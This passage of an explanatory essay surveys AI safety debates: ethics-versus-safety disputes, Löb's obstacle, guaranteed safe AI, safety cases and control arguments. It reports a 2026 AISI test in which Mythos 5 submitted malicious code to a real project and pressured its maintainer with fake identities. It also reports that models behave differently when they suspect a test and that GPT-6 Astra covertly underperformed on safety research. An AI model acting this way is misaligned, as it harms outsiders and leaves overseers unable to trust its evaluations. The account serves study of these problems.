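This argument depends on the claim that talk of existential risk brings AI companies more investment and lighter regulation. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both effects. They think the success of ChatGPT better explains the surge of investment, and they point out that tobacco and energy companies typically played down the dangers of their products. Telling the public that AI might kill everyone would be a risky way to avoid regulation. They also cite whistleblowers who complained in 2024 that OpenAI's contracts discouraged staff from warning regulators about safety risks.

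A company can, however, talk freely about distant dangers while keeping quiet about specific ones, so the complaint against OpenAI is weak evidence for either side. The cuts to trust and safety teams fit the critics' account, but they also fit ordinary cost-cutting. And even if the framing is profitable, it may be correct, just as fire is a real danger even though insurers profit from the fear of it. The argument gives governments a good reason to seek advice from people who own no shares in AI companies, but not to dismiss the danger.

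### The argument from eugenics

Gebru has gone further with the philosopher Émile P. Torres. Their paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) traces much of the drive to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. The acronym stands for a group of movements that includes transhumanism and longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a leading moral priority. Gebru and Torres argue that racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread among those trying to build AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power.

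Some of the links are easy to confirm, such as the Singularity Institute's close ties to transhumanism. But a claim's bad origins do not make it false. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical concept of correlation, which researchers who study bias use every day. The important premise is that people in these movements now hold discriminatory attitudes more often than other computer scientists do, and that this affects what they build. Tracing the history of their ideas cannot test that premise. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) warn against the oversimplified belief that AI safety researchers are all committed to a strong form of longtermism.

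The argument also applies better to companies that build AGI than to people who want to stop them. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. Yampolskiy took a similar position in 2011, accepting AI in limited domains but calling for restrictions on AGI research. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also argues against pursuing AGI, but its reasons depend less on history. One is that researchers cannot agree on what AGI is.

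### Who may say what safety means

Lazar, a philosopher, and Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, argue that the field's expertise is too narrow and its technical agenda inadequate. They believe only a sociotechnical approach, which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it, can limit the dangers. Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, raised a related point at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 when she asked about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, "is that not existential for her?" Wang interprets this as asking "safety for whom?", a question people seldom ask when they are thinking of humanity as a whole.

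This objection assumes that a group made up mostly of computer scientists will overlook harms, or kinds of evidence, that others would notice. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Studying People to Study AI*. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. The technical researchers tended to value studies of human subjects less than the others did, and they collaborated less with other disciplines. The study recruited mainly through a conference that brings the two camps together, so the difference may be larger elsewhere.

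Bo and colleagues also describe a mistake that researchers' preference for their own methods seems to have caused. Researchers in explainable AI built many methods on the assumption that people make better decisions when a program explains itself. Later experiments found that explanations can lead people to rely too much on the program and make worse decisions.

Some safety researchers accept part of the objection. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, a 2025 essay, deals only with technical means but says that these alone cannot prevent mass surveillance or the strengthening of authoritarian governments. Lazar and Nelson do not propose doing without engineers, who are still needed to find out whether a model is tampering with its tests.

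### What safety researchers reply

Safety researchers defend their choice of problem partly by pointing to its size. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI leads to an outcome such as extinction at 5 percent. With about 8 billion people alive, work that lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 would save 800,000 lives on average. Extinction is also the extreme case of harm without redress, since nobody would be left to compensate. But the estimate of lives saved depends on a guess about how much the work lowers the risk. If it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 billion, it would save less than one life on average, and nobody can yet measure which figure is closer to the truth.

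Another reason for choosing to work on the control of advanced AI was that hardly anyone outside a few small institutes was studying it in 2011. The first few people to work on a problem can usually achieve more than the same number joining a crowded field. This reason has weakened as companies and governments have put money into the subject. It also never implied that present harms were getting enough attention, and the two main conferences on AI ethics began only in 2018.

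A stronger reply is that the two camps often study failures with the same technical causes. The programs in *Gender Shades* may have failed on darker-skinned women because their training data included few of them, which is close to what Amodei and colleagues call distributional shift. The American health care program that treated past spending as a measure of medical need had the wrong objective, like the cleaning robot that earns points for using bleach. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that both fields work on shifting data, misleading benchmarks and ways to explain what a model is doing. But a technical remedy would not have helped with the British police, because they had a less biased option and argued against it.

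Finally, engineers complain that a demand for justice does not tell them what to change in a model. Suppose a program checks benefit claims in two districts, and in both it flags 80 percent of the fraudulent claims and 10 percent of the honest ones. If half the claims are fraudulent in one district and a tenth in the other, then 89 percent of the flags are correct in the first district but only 47 percent in the second. The engineers can make flags equally reliable in both districts only by letting the error rates differ. Someone has to decide which inequality is worse, and a demand for justice does not settle that.

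AI ethics researchers can accept this arithmetic but conclude that, if the choice is political, the people the program judges should have a say in it. Many of their demands do not concern the model. Detroit's police reduced their searches by 91 percent in two years because of lawsuits and new rules, which did not require better software.

### Confrontation, disengagement, coexistence and bridging

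Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways the AI ethics and AI safety camps deal with each other. They collected 3,555 papers published up to July 2025, half from the two AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two.

In radical confrontation, researchers try to discredit the other side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count 32 such papers and cite Gebru and Torres as an example. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to take this approach, though it is rare in both fields. It can help by exposing whose evidence researchers in a field take seriously, but it can do harm when it turns into accusations of bad faith.

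Disengagement means leaving the dispute alone. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* does this politely, acknowledging the problem of surveillance and moving on. By the model's scores, 95.4 percent of the papers are disengaged. That figure makes the camps look more hostile than they are, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scoring also counts every paper that simply has another subject. For example, a paper on noisy images has no particular reason to discuss welfare policy.

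Seventy-two papers fall under compartmentalised coexistence, in which each side states its concerns and nobody asks how they fit together. Biden's 2023 executive order did this in law. By Wang's account, it covers civil rights, job disruption and biosecurity, all under the name of safety. Harris did the same when she defined AI safety as covering threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, objected that even this broad definition kept policy anchored to the idea of "safe AI".

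The remaining 59 papers attempt critical bridging, in which researchers state their disagreements openly and look for problems they can work on together. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), an early attempt, argues that the social and political harm AI does now could make other threats to humanity worse. In 2025 Kasirzadeh put algorithmic bias and a future loss of control on one scale, as lesser and greater losses of human agency. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, at whose conference Bo and colleagues found most of their participants, tries to connect the researchers themselves.

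The scores behind these counts are rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, and their judgements at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own judgements. Still, the bridging and disengaged papers differ too much in subject for the scoring to explain. About 30 percent of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10 percent of the disengaged ones. None of the bridging papers deals with robustness against attack, a subject of 20 percent of the disengaged papers.

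The two camps therefore engage with each other over values but hardly at all over engineering, even though their safeguards can interfere with each other. Methods that reduce toxic language in a model, for example, have also biased its predictions against marginalised groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose that researchers from both fields study such conflicts together and find out who is harmed.

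## Whether engineering methods can assure a system that pursues goals

When safety engineers estimate how often a dangerous event will get past a safeguard, they normally assume that the event does not depend on the safeguard's weaknesses. For example, a faulty carbon monoxide sensor does not make a flue more likely to block. People who hold the control view think this assumption fails for a capable agent because, as Omohundro argued, an agent with a goal has reason to work around obstacles.

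Suppose there are 100 routes by which a system could do some kind of damage. A safeguard misses 99 of them one time in 1,000, and misses the last one nine times in ten because nobody thought of it. If a fault sends the system down a random route, the damage gets through

(99 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.9) / 100 ≈ 1 percent

of the time. If the system works out where the gap is, the figure is 90 percent. In general, engineers add up *pᵢmᵢ* over all routes, where *pᵢ* is the chance that the system takes route *i* and *mᵢ* is the chance that the safeguard misses it. For an agent that looks for gaps, *pᵢ* depends on *mᵢ*, and in the worst case the sum becomes the largest *mᵢ*.

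Engineers already have experience with people who get around safeguards. Locksmiths plan for burglars, and system safety covers operators who silence an alarm because it keeps going off. An agent may find a gap in a safeguard without a burglar's motives, simply by trying everything that could complete its task. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether anyone can get good evidence about the worst case. A proof covers every case its assumptions allow, unlike a test, which covers only the cases somebody tried. A safety case is an argument that the available proofs, tests and other evidence are enough.

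### Löb's theorem

Yampolskiy's grand challenge requires proofs of safety, ideally one produced by each generation of a self-improving machine. In 2012, Yampolskiy and Fox warned that Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, might make this impossible.

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. A formal system T that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs, such as "P is provable in T". In 1955, Martin Löb proved that if T proves "if P is provable in T, then P", then T also proves P.

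The theorem limits what T can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when T proves P itself. If T proved this for every P, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1, so a consistent T cannot do so.

The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's more famous result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if P is provable, then P". Adding the assumption that P is false gives a larger system, which can prove that T does not prove P. If T does not prove P, then adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction, so the larger system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. The assumption that P is false therefore contradicts T, so T proves P.

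Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out the consequence for self-improving machines in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an AI called A acts only when T proves the action is safe. A plans to build B, a faster machine that follows the same rule and uses the same T.

1. Before building B, A has to prove in T that whatever B does will be safe.
2. A cannot check B's actions one by one, because B is meant to think of plans that A cannot. A knows only that B takes an action *x* if T proves "*x* is safe".
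3. A therefore needs T to prove, for every *x*, "if T proves that *x* is safe, then *x* is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove "*x* is safe" for every *x*, including releasing a poison gas.
5. So either A cannot approve B, or T calls everything safe and A's approval is worthless.

A can approve B if A's system is stronger than B's, such as T with an added axiom that T's proofs are correct. But B then has the same difficulty with its own successor, which must use a still weaker system. An AI that starts with 1,000 such axioms, each stating that the proofs of the system below it are correct, can approve only 1,000 generations this way, whereas Yampolskiy wanted safety to last for thousands.

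Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around the obstacle for idealised agents. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, replaced proof with probability, giving up the certainty that made proof attractive. Its algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and eventually learns to treat its own later judgements as reliable. But this may take a very long time, and the algorithm needs far too much computation to be practical.

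The obstacle is narrower than Yampolskiy and Fox thought when they suggested it might stop an AI from proving "safety properties about itself". T can prove many particular facts about a program that uses T, for example that it never writes outside its own memory. But A cannot endorse all of B's future reasoning in advance. If B had to submit the proof for each action to a fixed checker, as Gordon's agents had to submit each new plan, nobody would need to endorse its reasoning. Today's AI agents do not wait for a proof before they act, so developers can learn little from the theorem about whether those agents are safe.

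### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including Russell and Omohundro, proposes a use of proof that avoids Löb's obstacle because the AI doesn't have to verify itself. The paper describes a family of methods with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier, which is a separate program, produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and people can check this certificate.

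Suppose an AI manages a regional electricity grid. The world model describes the physics of the power lines and the likely demand, and the specification forbids overloading any line. Each time the AI proposes a schedule, the verifier tries to prove that the chance of an overload is below some limit. If the verifier cannot prove this, a simpler controller takes over. As with Rushby's check on loading plans for aircraft, nobody needs to understand how the AI arrived at the schedule.

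Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that such proofs are about symbols, whereas people want guarantees about the physical world. He argues that nobody has a good enough world model for the threats people fear most, or is likely to get one soon. To rule out dangerous DNA sequences, for example, a verifier would need a model of what any sequence could do inside a human body.

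The guarantee can be no better than the world model. If the verifier proves that an overload has at most probability ε according to the model, and the model is seriously wrong with probability δ, then the real probability can be as high as about

ε + δ.

If ε is 1 in 100,000 and δ is 1 percent, the total is about 1 percent, and a proof a thousand times stronger would hardly change it.

The AI may also make δ worse. A flaw in the world model might affect only one possible schedule in 10,000, but those schedules can look especially good because the model leaves out what is wrong with them. An AI that searches thousands of schedules for the cheapest one that passes the verifier is quite likely to choose a flawed one. This is the same problem as with the safeguard and the 100 routes, and it arises here even though the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone.

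Supporters can answer that a model does not have to be accurate if it errs on the side of caution. Engineers who don't know exactly how much power a line can carry can assume the lowest plausible figure. This works for a power grid, where people know which quantities matter, but much less well for an assistant that writes emails, negotiates contracts and edits software. Guaranteed safe AI looks promising for systems with bounded tasks and well-understood physics, which are also the systems that conventional safety engineers find easiest.

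### Proofs about ordinary software

AI has greatly reduced the effort needed to prove properties of software. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude first had to fix bugs in some of them. An earlier landmark, the proof that the small operating system kernel seL4 is correct, took experts 20 person-years.

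A checking program examines every step and rejects mistaken or dishonest proofs, so people can trust these proofs without trusting Claude. Yampolskiy wanted a confined machine to give answers that are hard to find but easy to check, and a proof is a good example. The statement proved can still be narrow. One of the 123 results, for instance, is that single-threaded test programs built from a certain library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs.

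Engineers could use the same method to prove that the code that runs a language model never writes outside its memory, but that would not show that the model is safe. The code does little more than multiply and add, and it would be just as correct if it ran a model that attacked people. The model's behavior depends on billions of numbers set by training.

A proof about those numbers faces two difficulties. The first is that a trained network has no labelled parts. Programmers divide ordinary code into parts with known purposes, and a prover can establish what each part does and then combine the results. Nor is it feasible to try every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments allows 10⁵⁰ inputs only ten items long. The second difficulty, which would remain even with a perfect prover, is that "never harms a stranger" has no exact meaning inside the computer, unlike "never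 writes outside its memory". The same command to upload a file may be routine in one project and an attack in another, depending on who owns the project and what they have agreed to.

The proofs are more useful for the software around a model. A company could use a verified program to decide which websites an agent may reach, so that the agent has fewer bugs to exploit. This helps engineers who want barriers that hold whatever the agent does, but it does not show whether the barriers are in the right places.

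### Safety cases

Since nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe, some developers and government institutes have turned to safety cases, which operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have used for decades. A safety case starts with a main claim about a particular use, such as "this agent will not leak patients' records while maintaining the hospitals' booking system". The writer divides this claim into smaller ones, supports each with evidence, and states the assumptions that connect them. Critics can then challenge any piece of evidence or any step from evidence to claim.

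*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and three colleagues, classifies the arguments that AI developers could use to show that their systems are safe. Three of these types of argument differ in how an agent that responds to its surroundings could defeat them.

| Argument | Claim | Typical evidence | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not do the harm if it tried | Tests of dangerous abilities | It performs below its real ability |
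| Control | Safeguards would stop it if it tried | Trials in which people make a model attack the safeguards | It finds a gap that the trials missed |
| Trustworthiness | It would not try | Tests of its behaviour and studies of its training | It behaves well only when it suspects a test |

Clymer and colleagues also describe deference, in which developers rely on the judgement of AI advisers they have reason to trust. Inability arguments become harder to make as models improve, so developers of capable agents have to rely more on the other kinds of argument.

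In *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the British institute and the non-profit laboratory Redwood Research show what a control argument might look like. They imagine an agent that works inside an AI company and might try to leak secret data. A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, builds the most dangerous version of the agent it can and tests it against the company's safeguards. The company then uses the results to estimate an upper limit on the real risk. This addresses the worst case directly, because the red team deliberately looks for gaps. The argument depends on the red team being at least as good as the agent at finding gaps, and on the safeguards working as well in daily use as in the trial.

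Anthropic has published similar documents about its own models. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, followed a 2025 pilot that METR reviewed. The update sets out the ways the model could cause harm, the method for assessing the risk, and evidence about the model's training, its past use and its ability to keep secrets or reason out of sight. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model yet, but added that the model sometimes took worrying actions to get around obstacles and that the company had found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. The overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models", according to a passage quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

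A developer's own safety case deserves some suspicion because the developer wants the conclusion to be true. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for the type. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The engineers had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. Anthropic's willingness to list its own errors is a good sign, but an independent reviewer with the power to delay a release would be a better safeguard.

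Government institutes mostly contribute evidence to such cases. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes methods the British institute has developed for testing models. In later tests, UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. It did not conclude that they never would, because the tests covered few situations and the models might have behaved differently when they recognised a test. Mythos Preview was also about twice as likely as the older Opus 4.6 to continue with sabotage.

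### The July 2026 test

Three months after Anthropic's April report, a related model, Claude Mythos 5, acted against people who had nothing to do with its task. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which seven models had to find protected data in a simulated network. In 10 of those runs, models took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In a separate incident that month, GPT-5.6 Sol and other OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face.

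In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, prevented harm.

System safety engineers would ask, following Leveson, which control should have kept the model away from real people. AISI had deliberately given the models live internet access so that they could download tools and the test would be realistic. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, to measure what the models could do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms both choices. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, and the runs had no monitor designed for the exercise. In some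 runs, a mistake in the task's setup led the model to infer that it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise.

AISI also admits that it had judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. Dobbe warns about this kind of gradual drift towards danger. On this view, the conduct of Mythos 5 was a hazard that the designers should have planned for. AISI largely agrees, concluding that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

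People who hold the control view would compare the models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent. The other six models, with the same internet access, did so in one of their 79 runs, or 1.3 percent. One Mythos 5 agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent and the contrast is less clear. But Anthropic also replayed the worst run from one point and found a similar difference. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays, and three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

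A simple explanation would be that Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, as it often stated in its reasoning. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation for AISI in simulations with no internet connection. They inserted up to 16 clarifications into the notes the model had written on its progress, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it what it thought of the attack.

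With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task, but when it continued the task, it attacked just as often as before. With all 16 clarifications, it attacked in all 25 trials. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 trials in 25. The direct prohibition worked much better than facts about who would be harmed, but like a warning label, it made attacks less likely without making them impossible.

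Järviniemi and colleagues call the model's reasoning "motivated" because its invalid arguments all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated the maintainer's use of an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was not human. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finished tasks and so favoured convenient conclusions, though they had little direct evidence about the training. Most of the other models also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. This finding depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

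To measure how common the behaviour was, they also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises, several times each. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason that appeared in its reasoning.

| Model | Attempts, percent of runs | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Harm, or outside the task |
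| Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Harm, or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1 | Harm, or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Harm, or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | Harm, or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw no workable way to attack, so a weaker barrier or a more capable version might have changed the result. This supports both the system safety view, because the obstacles worked, and the control view's premise that agents adjust to the safeguards they meet. The result for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of its runs it stated that the exercise was giving it made-up results.

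Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs. If its true rate were 1 percent, there would be only a 5 percent chance of that result in independent runs, so a tester would normally conclude that the rate is probably lower. Inspectors can reason this way about a valve because it can't tell when it is being inspected, but a model that suspects a test may behave differently. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Anthropic models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that they were in a test of alignment. As a hypothetical example, if a model suspected this in 80 percent of runs and always behaved well when it did, only the other 60 runs would show how it behaves in work it believes is real. Those 60 runs could not rule out a rate of nearly 5 percent in such work.

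Evidence other than tests is also at risk. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 finding that the model did worse work, without disclosing it, when a task was presented as safety research.

The incident required both a model inclined to go beyond its task and a setup that let it reach strangers. Mythos 5 could not have contacted the maintainer without internet access, but most of the other models had the same access and left outsiders alone. For the next test, a barrier between the model and outsiders is the better remedy, because AISI can install it now without first understanding the model. AISI (2026) calls protections that work however a model behaves "essential" and treats the alignment failure as a separate matter that needs study.

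The control view is more convincing about what happens outside the laboratory. An agent that maintains software for a company may need the internet, colleagues' accounts and permission to change code, so the company cannot simply take them away. Anthropic made a similar point in a statement included in The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, saying that the underlying failures are not necessarily specific to cybersecurity tests. Barriers are also sometimes missing by accident, as in three other incidents Anthropic reported that July, when its models reached the internet because somebody had misconfigured a test environment.

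### What evidence would move each side

The July incident alone should not convince a system safety engineer that barriers fail against capable agents, because the important barrier was missing. AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of the isolated test system or attack the institute's own computers. A better test would repeat the exercise with the network controls AISI is now building, which limit what an agent can reach. If agents kept getting past controls that had stopped ordinary faults and skilled human attackers, engineers would have to give up the usual calculation.

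Researchers could also test the assumption behind that calculation by giving an agent the same task many times in a closed simulation, leaving one forbidden route less well guarded and changing which one from run to run. If the agent's attempts did not follow the weak point, engineers could keep multiplying the rate of attempts by the rate of failures. If they did, safety would depend only on the weakest route. The case for conventional methods would grow stronger as more capable agents passed this test.

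People who hold the control view should worry less if training reliably removes such behaviour without making models better at recognising tests. Some encouraging evidence suggests that training matters more than ability. When AISI tested five models for cheating in cybersecurity exercises, it found no clear link between capability and cheating, and concluded that training techniques had a substantial influence, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The fall from 60 percent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 would be much stronger evidence if the newer model had not been much more suspicious of the test. Records of real work, which a model is less likely to mistake for a test, could help show whether the improvement is genuine.

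A long run of good results would not satisfy someone who expects a dangerous model to behave well until it is strong enough to resist. To make this fear testable, people who hold it would have to say in advance how a model of a given ability should behave if they are right. They might predict, for example, that it will break more rules when it believes nobody is checking. Developers could then look for that difference in each new model.

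## Whether AI safety is one field or several

People who set speed limits for robot arms, people who count wrongful arrests and people who study how an AI agent might sabotage its overseers are all trying to prevent harm from AI. They mostly go to different conferences, and some of them doubt that the others' problems are real. Money and influence depend on whether they belong to one field.

### Three definitions

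Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three definitions of AI safety and defend the widest, which they call the Safety Conception. Under this definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI systems. The Catastrophic Conception restricts the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic harm from future systems. The Engineering Conception restricts it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and analysing risks.

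The definitions sort familiar kinds of work differently:

| Work | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring how often face recognition fails on darker-skinned women | In | Out | In |
| Limiting the speed of a robot arm near people | In | Out | In |
| Arguing that agents with almost any goal will seek resources | In | In | Out |
| Designing licences for very large training runs | In | In | Out |
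| Working out how to compensate people whom police wrongly arrested | Out | Out | Out |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would accept the wide definition if asked, but do not follow it in practice. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, starts with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 experts about the field's aims, fits this pattern. Its first question is whether there will be a human-level AI, and a specialist in biased hiring software would have no particular reason to hold a view on that.

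### The case for the wide definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge the definitions by whether they explain why the work that everybody regards as AI safety belongs together, and whether using them would help to reduce harm.

They argue that most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models, and that little of it has any special connection with catastrophe. The text a language model was trained on leads it to produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb. A definition based on catastrophe separates these two problems, although the same remedy may work for both. A definition based on engineering leaves out philosophical work on whether intelligent agents have reason to seek power, which has been part of the field from the beginning. The wide definition covers all of this work. A still wider one would include projects that do not aim to reduce harm,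 leaving the field without a common aim.

However, a shared aim does little to explain what makes research a single field. Surgeons, sewer engineers and anti-smoking campaigners all try to prevent early deaths, but that doesn't explain why surgeons read other surgeons' work. The aim can also be hard to determine. Suppose two teams run the same experiment on photographs with wrong labels, one to win a contest and the other to prevent wrongful arrests. Under the wide definition, only the second team is doing AI safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini raise a similar objection to the Catastrophic Conception, under which two papers can report similar experiments but only the one that mentions future catastrophe counts. Their own definition has a milder form of this weakness, since almost anyone who works on AI can mention some harm.

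The second test compares three imagined research communities, one for each definition. The wide definition's community ranks projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent, and consults experts only for what they know about preventing it. The other two do the same after excluding some projects and experts. The wide definition can hardly lose under this setup, because the best project on a whole list is always at least as good as the best project on part of it.

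This holds only if people can rank the projects, and often they cannot, because nobody can yet measure how much a piece of work lowers the risk of extinction. A funder comparing such work with a better test for face recognition will probably choose whichever is easier to measure or more admired by colleagues. Separate fields give some protection against this. In the 2000s a handful of people studied the control of superintelligence because their institutes did nothing else, and they would probably have lost an open competition for grants. Work on bias needs similar protection, because multiplying a small chance of extinction by eight billion lives can make it seem unimportant by comparison.

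Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that work on catastrophe would suffer under their definition. They answer that it would no longer take priority automatically, but still would whenever it had more merit. They suspect that it usually does not, but give no estimate. Most of the practical disagreement between the camps is about whether this work has more merit, so the definition does not settle their dispute.

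### Does anyone hold the Engineering Conception?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini find the Engineering Conception "suggested" in a 2023 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. In the passages they quote, Weidinger and colleagues call for an approach "inspired by" system safety that could coordinate the work of the ethics and safety communities. This proposal for cooperation does not imply that a philosopher who uses no engineering methods is outside the field.

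They also list thirteen works that connect AI safety with safety engineering, including the 2012 revision by Yampolskiy and Fox and Dobbe's chapter on system safety, but concede that some of these only propose borrowing lessons from it. Yampolskiy, who named the field, is a poor example of the strict view. He wanted to supplement the philosophers' work, and his original programme included review boards and a denial of robot rights, neither of which is engineering.

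It is also unclear how much the Engineering Conception would exclude. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think it rules out proposals to license large training runs. But in Leveson's theory of accidents, a regulator is one of the controllers, and a licence is a constraint that the regulator enforces on developers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini classify research on wrongly specified rewards as hazard identification, and Omohundro's argument that a chess robot would resist being unplugged seems to belong there too. If "engineering" covers all this, the definition excludes little, but none of the quoted authors clearly limits it to calculation and testing. The danger Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe still exists in practice, because a funder who supports only work with measurable results applies the narrow definition without stating it.

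### What the wide definition leaves out

Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the potential objection that a definition this broad includes everything by listing what it excludes: research on whether those who use AI hold power legitimately, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, on transparency as valuable in itself, and on ways AI could help people flourish. Work that questions whether an outcome is harmful, or whether anyone can measure it, often falls outside the definition as well.

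These exclusions are awkward for a definition meant to include AI ethics. The wide definition covers the error rates that AI ethics researchers measure but not their questions about redress. For example, Kimberlee Williams, who was jailed after a face recognition error, wants an apology. That would be a matter of justice, and it would prevent harm only if it made the police more careful next time.

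The definition also includes people who have never thought of themselves as AI safety researchers, such as an economist who looks for ways to soften job losses from automation or an engineer who cuts the electricity needed to train a model. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define a field as any "recognizably cohesive community of researchers". By that standard, establishing that the field exists requires evidence of who publishes with whom, and on what topics, in addition to a definition.

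### A search for "robust"

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined whether AI safety research is mostly about extinction. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large databases of mainly peer-reviewed work for papers that contained a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as training or operation. They found 2,666 papers and added 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, that did not give the need for safe AI as a motive, or that applied only to one narrow use, which left 383 of the 2,783.

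Sorted by the risk they addressed, from most common to least, the papers dealt with:

1. noise and outliers in data
2. lack of monitoring
3. wrongly specified systems
4. lack of control over a system
5. unsafe exploration
6. deliberate attacks
7. conditions that change over time
8. undesirable behaviour, such as an agent that rewrites its own code or tampers with its reward

The few papers on malevolent or superintelligent AI are in the smallest group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology, and that its usual association with extinction is too narrow.

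The search terms partly explain the result. In statistics and machine learning, "robust" is the ordinary word for a method that still works when some of the data are wrong, so a search for it returns many papers on noise and outliers, including papers on training classifiers with mistaken labels. Requiring a safety motive removes only some of these. A search for "deceptive" or "shutdown" would have turned up different papers.

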